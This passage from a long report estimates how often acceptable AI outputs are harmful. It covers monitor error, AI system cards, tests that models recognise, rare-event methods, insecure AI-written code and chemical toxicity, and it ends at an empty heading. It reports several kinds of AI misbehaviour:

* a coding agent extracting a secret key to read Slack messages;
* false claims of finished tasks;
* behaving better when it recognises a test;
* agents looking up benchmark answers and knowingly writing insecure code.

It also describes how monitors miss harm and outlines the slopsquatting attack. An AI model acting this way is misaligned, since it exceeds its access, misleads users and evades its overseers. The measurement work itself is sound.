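Here it gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, as it should. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 1.05%, the same flags give an h of 0.04%, and if it is 0.95%, an h of 0.16%. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely takes about 150,000 outputs already known to be harmless.

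Having people check all 1,089 flags is cheaper and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the ten harmful outputs that the judge missed among nearly 99,000 unflagged ones. A random check of 1,000 unflagged outputs would probably find none of them, and finding none would still be compatible with almost 300 harmful outputs in the unflagged group. To learn how much the judge misses, an evaluator has to add outputs already known to be harmful. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, at least for harms like the planted ones, since a judge that spots every missing password may overlook a subtler security flaw. Long recommends a similar approach, in which a cheap judge scores everything and a small set of better labels corrects its bias.

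OpenAI's monitor illustrates the problem at very low rates. Its level 4 is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. OpenAI says the only level 4 flags so far have been false alarms or have come from artificial tests of the monitor. At level 3 and above, the monitor flagged 34 of the 54,218 tasks. If it flagged one in every 2,000 harmless tasks, about 27 of those 34 flags would be mistakes.

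### Reporting an interval

When a sample contains harmful outputs, the usual statistics for proportions give an interval for h. In the opening example, 20 of the 400 acceptable programs were leaky, so the estimate of h is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%.

When a sample contains no harmful outputs, the estimate needs an upper limit, because the true harmful share may still be above zero. If that share is h, the probability that n independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − h)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of h that makes this probability 5%, which is very nearly 3/n. If none of 3,000 outputs is harmful, the upper limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 harmful outputs a day at a million uses a day. Lowering that number to ten would require 300,000 outputs with no harmful ones.

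Only acceptable outputs count towards n, so if 40% pass, getting 3,000 of them takes 7,500 attempts. The limit also depends on how many harmful outputs the judge catches. If it flags none of the 3,000 samples, the limit is 0.11% for a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and 0.2% for one that catches half.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what to look for. Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their search would detect any that appeared at least ten times. On those assumptions, finding nothing new rules out a kind of misbehaviour that occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies. If a perfect judge checked the same sample for a fault named in advance and found none, the limit would be about one in 233,000.

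### What system cards report

Companies' safety reports often give separate rates for safe responses to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and some of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. A model could score perfectly on both measures and still give dangerous answers to harmless requests.

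OpenAI's simulated coding tasks come closer to measuring this. The requests came from OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra redid the last turn of each task while another model simulated the tools' responses, and the monitor judged the result partly by reading the model's reasoning. It flagged 0.063% of outputs at level 3 or above, with a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 0.09% that doesn't account for the monitor's mistakes. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 0.135%. In one flagged case, an employee asked why notifications were arriving twice, and the model extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. These rates cover all outputs, with no test of whether they were acceptable, and the requests came from one company's engineers. OpenAI treats the rates mainly as a sign of the risk inside the company.

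The same system card reports a much higher rate for ordinary office work in settings designed to cause trouble. The tasks involved email, sales and project management, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused files and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.0% of them, even with the default instructions about asking for confirmation. The requests in both tests were harmless, so most readers would call both figures rates on benign prompts, but the second is nearly 50 times the first. The difference comes partly from what each test counted as harm and partly from how OpenAI chose the tasks.

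Williams and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures for chat, using GPT-5 Thinking to judge replies from GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies in real traffic, they found 322 in which the model presented something as fact although its own reasoning indicated otherwise, 259 in which it falsely claimed to have finished a task, and 5 in which it reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. None of these requires a user with bad intentions. Other categories, such as help with illegal conduct, mostly depend on what the user asks for. The published rates cover ordinary traffic, which includes some harmful requests, and don't separate users with bad intentions from other users.

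### Tests built from known failures

Test sets often consist of requests that have caused trouble before. They help developers check whether old faults have been fixed, but are of little use for estimating how often those faults occur. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 includes such a request, the model fails in 20% of those conversations, and it never fails in the rest. The failure rate would be 20% on a test made up only of those conversations, but 0.02% in ordinary use. Calculating the second rate from the first requires knowing how common such conversations are in ordinary use.

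OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are a set of this kind, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues give GPT-5.4's results on them next to its rates in real traffic:

| Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Rate in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.0037% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
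| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% |

In the first five categories the test rate is between about 60 and 1,200 times the ordinary rate, so no single conversion factor would work. In the last two the test found no faults, although they occurred in real use. A test set built around old failures can miss new ones and can mislead about trends. When a category's real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, Challenging Prompts showed the right direction in 7 of 13 cases, about what guessing would achieve, while simulation with ordinary conversations did so in 12 of the 13. OpenAI warns in its system card that error rates on challenging prompts of this kind do not represent average traffic.

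### Tests that a model recognises

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify records of GPT-5.2's work as coming from tests or from real use. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations, relying largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. This shows that the tests are recognisable, but not that GPT-5.2 recognised them at the time or changed its behaviour. Statements that it was being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

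How much this could distort a rate depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of test cases, behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise misbehaves as often as in real use. The measured rate is then (1 − r) times the true rate. If a model recognised 99% of its test cases, the true rate could be a hundred times the measured one. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, which would hide about a tenth of the misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tested the model before release, found awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, which would hide about half. Both percentages count only the awareness that the model wrote down, so r may be higher. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its three days of testing were not substantial evidence for or against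 the model's alignment.

Tests can also overestimate harm, because a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be careless about damage. Using real requests is the best remedy for both errors, but the setting must also be realistic. OpenAI checks this by showing a judge one real and one simulated record and asking which is real. The judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

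### Rates too low to sample

Direct sampling fails when a harm is severe enough to matter even at a rate of one in ten million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified version of the problem, estimating how likely a small model is to produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) in response to random prompts of a given kind. Methods that searched for prompts likely to trigger the token had smaller average errors than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. A single token is much simpler than a harmful answer, which can take countless forms.

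In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic harms. They measured each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A question that gets a safe answer once may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten, and the difference helps to predict what happens when many more people ask it.

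Their forecast concerns the riskiest questions. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that −log p(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate that factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and use it to extrapolate to larger n. Suppose one question in 100 reaches a probability of 10^−6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4. Then −log p(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should be about 2.7 at one question in 10,000 and 1.8 at one in 100,000. Among 100,000 questions, the riskiest should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no question in the small test had a probability above about one in 10,000.

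To test this, they had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for the riskiest question, 72% were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and not just the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

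Another of their experiments is closer to harm from ordinary use. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and measured how often these led it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of how many sets would do so were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on the bell curve. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million problem. However, the models are now old, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in practice.

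The extrapolation assumes that users will keep asking the same kinds of questions, and that the worst questions follow the same trend as the less bad ones. It would fail for a model that behaves perfectly unless a request contains one rare word, because no smaller test would show a trend. Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale.

Several methods from 2026 are designed to find rare harmful outputs directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the harm is common and correcting for the change. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each was 1,000 times less likely from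 the original, the estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. On small open models, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss harms that the original produces but the unsafe version rarely does. The researchers also found that innocent rewording of a question can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, which is another reason to sample many requests.

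*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces rare outputs, using only its answers. The method selects the prompts with the most extreme results, generates variations with results at least as extreme, and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the top tenth, the last group represents one prompt in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method works only for harms that come in degrees, because each round selects prompts by how extreme their results are. The prompts were also strings of tokens derived from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

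*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a weakness of using importance sampling to search for rare triggers. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no trigger, so the estimate drops to zero. This zero is more dangerous than a zero from ordinary sampling, which at least comes with an upper limit of 3/n, where n is the number of samples.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for this, so that the estimate still reflects real use. Suppose a filter picks out the riskiest 1% of conversations, and an evaluator checks 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the rest. If the evaluator finds ten harmful outputs in the risky group, the rate there is 0.2%, which adds 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate. If the evaluator finds none in the other group, the upper limit on the rate for the remaining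 99% of conversations is 0.06%. Almost all the remaining uncertainty then comes from conversations the filter did not flag, which could contain thirty times as many harmful outputs as the flagged ones.

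## Generated code: how often working programs are insecure

For code, automated tests can check both parts of the definition of h. Functional tests check whether a program does its job, which makes it acceptable. Security tests check whether it has a flaw an attacker could exploit, which counts as the stated harm for now.

### Two sets of tests

The insecure share of 79.3% used as an example earlier comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, which introduces a benchmark called SusVibes. Vibe coding means describing software to an AI agent and using the result with little or no review. SusVibes consists of 186 requests for features in 100 real Python projects. Zhao and colleagues built each task from an old security fix:

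1. They find a change in which a project's developers repaired a security flaw, and go back to the version just before it.
2. An AI agent deletes the flawed code along with the feature it belongs to.
3. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do without mentioning security.
4. A third agent checks that the request covers everything in the developers' repaired code. If it doesn't, the process returns to step 2 with a larger deletion.

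The functional tests were already in the project before the repair, and the developers added the security tests with it. On average, a task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. Five software engineering experts then looked for security tests that would reject a safe solution only because it differed from the developers' own, and revised those tests where they could.

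The agent with the most working solutions was SWE-Agent, a program that lets a model edit and run code, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced a working solution for 57.0% of the tasks, and one that was also secure for 11.8%. This means 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure, even though its instructions included a reminder to follow best security practices.

One task was to write code that restores a user's login session from a cookie. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that read the session's start time and maximum length but never checked whether the session had expired, so someone who stole a cookie could still use the account months later. Functional tests easily miss this kind of flaw because they mostly check that legitimate users can do what they should.

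Models that are better at making features work are not always better at making them secure. Claude 4 Sonnet solved far more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the tasks that all four models in the study solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

### Tasks that people had already got wrong

Every SusVibes task comes from a case where a developer wrote vulnerable code and somebody later noticed, so SusVibes, like other tests built from known failures, overstates the rate for ordinary requests. If one ordinary request in 20 were as prone to vulnerabilities as these tasks and the rest were safe, h would be only about 4% overall.

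The choice of tasks also rules out a comparison with people. The developers' first versions failed the security tests every time because Zhao and colleagues kept only tasks where they did. The agent avoided the flaw in a fifth of its working solutions, but other developers might have avoided it too. For these tasks, 79.3% may even be too low, since the security tests check for one known flaw and a solution that passes them may have others.

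Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, used a similar method for 105 tasks in C and C++, where memory-handling errors are a common source of security flaws. They traced each flaw back to the change that introduced it and gave the agent the same code and requirement the developer had then. SusVibes instead starts from the version just before the repair, which may be long after the original mistake. The best agent, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 23.8%. About half of its working solutions therefore counted as insecure, because they repeated the developer's flaw or an automatic scanner flagged a possible new one.

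The new alarms are useful because nobody chose the tasks for those flaws. Across all agents, 4.9% of attempts worked and avoided the developer's flaw but raised a new alarm. Since no agent solved more than half the tasks, that is at least about 10% of working solutions. However, Chen and colleagues checked a sample of alarms by hand and found that about half were false.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers'. When they excluded alarms that the developer's own change also triggered, the 4.9% fell to 2.6%. They conclude that people introduce fewer such problems than agents do. But this comparison doesn't count alarms that only the developer's code triggered, so it is weak evidence about who writes safer code.

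### Applications already online

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, avoided the problem of chosen traps by auditing software that people had put online. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first version and at least 90% of the later changes and lines of code. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and the team picked 200 of them at random.

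Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports, and merging duplicates left 2,125 possible flaws. An AI agent then tried to exploit each one harmlessly, and two of the researchers independently checked those that remained. They confirmed 1,186 flaws and rated 65.77% of them high or critical. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable flaw.

The only acceptance test here was that somebody thought the application good enough to publish. A whole application is also much larger than one feature. Deng and colleagues found 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines of code, and an average SusVibes solution has 175 lines. If flaws were spread evenly, about 7% of features that size would contain one. That is close to the rate suggested by the new alarms in SecureVibeBench and far below 79.3%. It also fits with 91% of applications having a flaw, since an application made of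 35 such features would have a 92% chance of containing at least one flaw if the features failed independently. The same code can therefore look fairly safe or almost certainly unsafe, depending on how much of it counts as one output.

Deng and colleagues attributed the flaws to eight causes, which they grouped into three classes. Knowledge defects, where the agent or the user did not recognise or apply a security requirement, account for 63.4% of the flaws. Objective defects, where the agent put a quick result ahead of security, account for 23.1%. Memory defects, where the agent lost track of something it had started or planned, account for 13.5%.

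| Cause | Class | Flaws | Mainly an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule not followed | Knowledge | 658 | Yes |
| Safety step left to the user | Knowledge | 72 | Yes |
| Invented technical detail | Knowledge | 13 | No |
| Insecure instruction followed | Knowledge | 9 | No |
| Insecure design chosen for a quick demo | Objective | 174 | No |
| Protection weakened to fix an error | Objective | 100 | No |
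| Protection added in only some places | Memory | 110 | Yes |
| Unfinished task forgotten | Memory | 50 | Yes |

One application's sign-in code looked up a user by email address and logged that person in without checking a password. The agent had left a reminder to add the check once the database could store passwords, but the application went online without it. Anyone who knew a customer's email address could get into that customer's account.

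The four causes marked as omissions account for 890 flaws, or 75%. The count is rough because a program can break a rule such as "scramble passwords before storing them" by scrambling them badly as well as by not scrambling them. But if it is even roughly right, it is a serious problem for Fischer's argument that dangerous outputs are rare because they have to hit a small target. When the flaw is a missing password check, the safe program is the small target, because it has to pass the functional tests and also refuse unauthorised users, while the unsafe program only has to pass the tests. An agent can write the unsafe program without optimising for harm, or for anything beyond the tests.

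The effect of an omission depends partly on the framework, the ready-made structure on which programmers build an application. Some frameworks block a common attack by default, while others require the programmer to add the protection. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked two agents to build the same web application without specifying the security settings, then ran 33 attacks on the results. They attribute the overall scores mostly to the framework. Choosing a framework with safe defaults may therefore lower h more easily than choosing a better model.

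The audit has no fair human baseline. Deng and colleagues found faulty access control, which lets people reach data or functions they shouldn't, in 64% of the applications. OWASP, a foundation that tracks security risks, reports 3.74% for applications in general, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the kinds of software and the methods differ. A fair comparison would use the same method to audit applications of similar size that people wrote without AI.

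### Counting with scanners

Scanners can check far more code than people can, so the largest comparisons rely on them. Veracode, which sells security tools, tested more than 150 models for its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). It gave each model 80 short functions to complete, covering four programming languages and four types of flaw. Every function had both safe and unsafe completions, and the models had no instructions about security. Veracode's own scanner found no flaw in 55% of the completions, about the same share as two years earlier. A later edition put the average at 56% and the best model, GPT-5.5, at 68%, according to Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

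These averages depend on the mix of tasks. In the spring results, models passed 82% of the tasks about SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and 86% of those about weak encryption. They passed only 15% of the tasks about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run in another visitor's browser, and 13% of those about forged log entries. Veracode would have reported a pass rate above 80% if it had tested only the two easier types, and about 14% if it had tested only the two harder ones. The mix it used does not reflect how often each kind of task comes up in ordinary work.

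Veracode also checked only that the code was valid in its language, not that it did its job, so the 45% failure rate doesn't measure h for working programs.

Scanners also raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Chen and colleagues checked 120 pieces of code that a different scanner had flagged, and found that 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and 49.6% had no security problem. If half of Veracode's alarms were also false, its failure rate would be about 22% instead of 45%. But a scanner looks for patterns it has rules for, and may easily miss a login session that never expires. Deng and colleagues' method of trying to exploit each flaw removes most false alarms, but takes far more work per application.

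### Models from 2026

The security company Endor Labs has run newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes. The September results in the table come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, and the rest come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The last column is the share of working solutions that failed the security tests.

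| Date | Model and agent software | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-Agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 85.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 71.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57.1% |

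Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 completed the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.5's solutions were secure more than twice as often. A buyer who compared only how many features worked would have missed this difference. The earlier and later rows are only roughly comparable because Endor Labs revised its scoring after finding errors and forms of cheating that its first checks had missed.

Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure. Haynes notes that the two September models, from different companies, had nearly the same secure share of working solutions, and suspects that the difficulty lies more in the problem than in either model. That may be so, but the secure share was only about 30% for each company's previous model in the comparison, so there is no sign yet of a fixed limit. Veracode's flat results don't contradict this improvement, because Veracode had models complete isolated functions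 without mentioning security, while Endor Labs tested agents that could explore a whole project and were told to follow best security practices.

Haynes's example of a hard case comes from Vyper, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). The safe version copies an array's contents before recording its length. If the code records the length first, copying from an array into the same array can read or write past its end. The two versions differ only in the order of two lines, and both pass every functional test.

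Benchmark scores can also make agents look safer than they are, because the old flaws and their repairs are public. Wang, Peng and colleagues noticed in *SecureVibe* (2026) that agents working on SusVibes often searched online for the original repair, so they blocked such searches. A model may also remember a repair from its training data. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reports that removing memorised solutions cut Claude Opus 5's share of solutions that were both working and secure from 46.4% to 32.4%, but Fable 5.1's only from 41.3% to 37.4%. The table uses the lower figure for Fable 5.1. For GPT-6 Astra, Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) reports no confirmed cases of cheating.

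Because 57.1% of Fable 5.1's working solutions to these tasks are insecure, the selection factor is at most 1.75. Preventing people from deliberately installing the worst ones would therefore help little unless the company also reduced the number of flaws.

### What lowers the insecure share

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code, but it does little. Zhao and colleagues already included a general security reminder in the prompts for all their main results. They also gave Claude 4 Sonnet a list of weaknesses and told it to pick the relevant ones before starting each task. The share of tasks with working and secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share with working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When they instead named the exact type of weakness to avoid, 15.1% of tasks had working and secure solutions, and 55.4% had working ones. In both cases, more than 70% of the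 working solutions were still insecure.

Requiring separate steps works better. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, in which Ilya Kabanov tested four models. Without extra steps, 24% to 36% of answers were both working and secure. Asking the models to think harder did not make the code more secure and halved the number of working solutions. When the models first had to write a threat model, a description of how someone might attack the feature, the share of working and secure answers rose to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps made the process four to five times as expensive.

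Deng and colleagues tested remedies on 70 flaws from their own audit. They restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized OpenAI model, to build the same feature again. With a short request from a non-expert, the flaw came back in 25.7% of attempts. Asking for code "ready for production" reduced this to 11.0%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions reduced it to 11.9%. Using a more powerful model made no real difference (26.2%). Detailed technical instructions, such as a professional might write, raised the rate to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records that detailed instructions led the agents to follow the specification literally and use less of their own judgement.

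A phrase about production more than halved the flaws in one study, while general reminders had little effect in the others. One possible reason for the difference is that most of the flaws in the replay test were ordinary ones, such as a missing access check, which an agent can avoid once it pays attention. The flaws in SusVibes had escaped experienced developers, and finding them takes more than attention.

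In about a fifth of the replays that reproduced a flaw, the agent had explicitly identified the risk and then written the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Wang and colleagues studied working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that those with a protection against the specific flaw the benchmark tests for were much more likely to pass the security tests. Solutions for which the agent had done general security testing passed slightly less often, perhaps because agents do more of it on hard tasks. Hints that named only the type of weakness barely helped, while hints with concrete attack inputs helped more. The difficulty seems to be working out how an attacker would exploit the particular piece of code.

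Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to plan for security, write protections and test them. For web applications built from scratch, rewarding the model for passing both sets of tests reduced the share of working solutions that were insecure from about 45% to 33%. For new features in existing projects, their best method reduced that share only from about 77% to 74%. Training only on examples of secure solutions raised the share of new-feature solutions that worked from 58.3% to 62.0%, but lowered the share that both worked and were secure from 13.3% to 9.3%.

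The remaining option is a stricter acceptance test. Once the company adds a security test for a particular flaw, no program with that flaw should pass, and h for that flaw falls to about zero. When Deng and colleagues ran the same task three times with the same settings, the results were mixed in 22% of cases, so a company with a good security test can often generate more programs until one passes. This doesn't work if every version has the flaw, and the company has to think of the test first. Without a test, somebody has to read the code. Haynes estimates that Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions cost $672 in computing and would cost about $7,800 in engineers' time to review, at half an hour each. All 156 need review because the functional tests don't show which 67 are secure.

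### From a flaw to a loss

Most of these flaws do no damage until somebody exploits them. If the stated harm is that someone steals customer records within a year, h has to include the chance of an attack. Suppose 57% of an agent's working programs have a flaw and attackers break into one flawed program in 100 each year. Then h for theft is only 0.57%, so the rarity reading can be true of thefts and false of flaws in the same set of programs.

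The low figure depends on attackers choosing programs at random, which they don't do. Although a company may pick its program blindly, an attacker can search the programs already in use for one with a suitable flaw, then send it the input that triggers the flaw. Even if only one program in 1,000 is flawed, an attacker who examines about 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding a flawed one, and checking that many is a modest job for software that scans websites automatically. A low share of flawed programs therefore protects most companies, but a patient attacker can still find a victim.

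AI also makes this search easier. Irregular's security evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), concludes that the model consistently finds and exploits serious flaws in a range of targets, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A given flaw may therefore become more likely to lead to a loss, even if agents write no more flaws than before.

Selection thus happens after the agent has written the program. The flaw that makes a deliberate theft possible is usually accidental, and a safeguard against deliberately choosing harmful programs would not have removed it. How much a lower flaw rate reduces thefts depends on whether flaws or attackers are scarcer. Suppose 910 of 1,000 applications are flawed and attackers have time for ten break-ins a month. Halving the number of flawed applications leaves 455, still far more than the attackers can use, so the number of thefts may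 hardly change. If only five applications were flawed, repairing one would remove a fifth of the targets. In either case, a company that repairs its own application protects its customers.

Some flaws expose personal data before any attack. One application in Deng and colleagues' audit saved copies of its database as ordinary files, on the assumption that the owner would keep them private. The files contained names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, and the owner published them on GitHub with the rest of the code. Deng and colleagues also found a healthcare platform that exposed a large amount of customer information. If public exposure counts as harm, the harm has already happened, but if harm requires unauthorised access to the data, it still takes an attacker.

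Invented package names give attackers another way to select after the code is written. Most programs depend on packages, which are ready-made code that an installer downloads by name from a public registry. Models sometimes write programs that call for a package that doesn't exist. Such a program normally fails to install, so it fails the functional tests and doesn't count towards h. But anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish a malicious package under one of them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. If the package also does what its name suggests, the unchanged program now installs, passes its tests and runs the attacker's code.

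Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 pass the tests and ten others fail only because they require the same missing package. None of the acceptable programs runs an attacker's code, so h is zero. After an attacker registers the missing package's name, 410 programs pass and ten of them are harmful, so h is 2.4%. No measurement of the acceptable programs before the registration could have revealed the danger. The attack works best if models invent the same name repeatedly, since one registration then reaches many users. A company can block it by allowing only packages from an approved list.

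There is much less evidence of actual losses than of flaws. Zhao and colleagues cite reports of exposed access keys and faulty logins in vibe-coded software, some of which attackers had already exploited. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025, with a severity score of 9.3, for sites built with Lovable, where missing database rules let strangers read users' data. Neither group estimates how many people lost data or money. Download counts would be a poor measure of the damage from invented packages, because security scanners and copies of the registry download new packages automatically. To confirm a loss from generated code, an investigator would have to trace the theft to a particular flaw or package and show that a model had put it there.

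## Chemistry: how often unselected compounds and procedures are dangerous

An AI system can help a chemist by proposing a compound or writing a laboratory procedure. A compound's danger comes from its structure, but a procedure can be dangerous because of what someone does with substances that may be fairly safe on their own. We therefore can't infer much about how often procedures are dangerous from how often compounds are, or the reverse. Both rates are harder to measure than the rate of flaws in code, because a company can test a program in seconds, while learning what a compound does to people takes years of testing on animals and patients.

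### Toxicity among tested chemicals

A simple starting point for compounds is the share of tested chemicals that are poisonous. *CATMoS* (Mansouri, Karmaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which US government scientists collected rat test results for 11,992 chemicals so that 35 research groups could build models that predict toxicity without animals. The tests measure the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half the rats, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower median lethal dose means a more toxic chemical.

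One of the groups published the number of chemicals in each class of the United Nations hazard scale. Gadaleta, Vuković and colleagues (2019), in *SAR and QSAR modeling*, give these counts for the 8,331 chemicals on which they trained their models:

| Median lethal dose (mg per kg) | Chemicals | Share | Share at this dose or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 165 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 to 50 | 538 | 6.5% | 8.4% |
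| 50 to 300 | 1,089 | 13.1% | 21.5% |
| 300 to 2,000 | 2,916 | 35.0% | 56.5% |
| Over 2,000 | 3,623 | 43.5% | 100% |

If people reacted as rats do, 5 milligrams per kilogram would be about a third of a gram for a 70-kilogram adult, and 2,000 would be 140 grams.

The harmful share of these chemicals is 2% if only the most toxic class counts as harmful, and 57% if the first four classes do. Compared with random choice, targeted selection could therefore make a harmful pick at most about 50 times as likely under the first definition and 1.8 times as likely under the second. The boundary of the safest class is not agreed either. The US Environmental Protection Agency includes only chemicals with lethal doses above 5,000 mg/kg, which are just 19.5% of these chemicals.

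These chemicals are not a random sample of all possible compounds. One of the source databases covers the active ingredients of pesticides, which are developed to kill something, and another covers hazardous substances. Both probably raise the toxic share. Companies may lower it by dropping obviously poisonous candidates before paying for formal tests. Mansouri and colleagues also left out mixtures, inorganic substances and compounds containing metals. Where a chemical had several results, they chose a low value, the median of the lowest quarter, which moves some chemicals into a more toxic class. It is unclear whether the true share among compounds that a chemist might plausibly make, for example, is higher or lower than the table suggests.

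These chemicals also have no job in common, so the table contains no acceptance test, and its shares are not values of h for any particular use. h can vary greatly with the use. Every effective rat poison kills rats, so if the stated harm is killing rats, h is 100%. As food colourings, toxic compounds have no obvious advantage over harmless ones.

A lethal dose also covers only one kind of harm. It doesn't show whether a chemical causes cancer after twenty years, explodes when heated or injures people who breathe it in. Nor does it show how much of the chemical anyone will use. A medicine in a toxic class can still be safe for patients who take a tiny fraction of a gram.

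Prediction models can serve as an acceptance test for new compounds. Gadaleta and colleagues report that their best models for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lethal dose is below 50, had a balanced accuracy above 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals that a model flags and the share of other chemicals that it passes. If both shares are 80% and 84 of 1,000 candidates are that toxic, the model passes 17 of the toxic candidates and 733 of the 916 others, so h falls from 8.4% to a little over 2% among the compounds it passes. This reduction may not carry over to molecules designed by AI, because the models are reliable only for chemicals similar to those in their training data, and a generator that proposes unfamiliar structures will often go outside that range.

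### Drugs that passed every test

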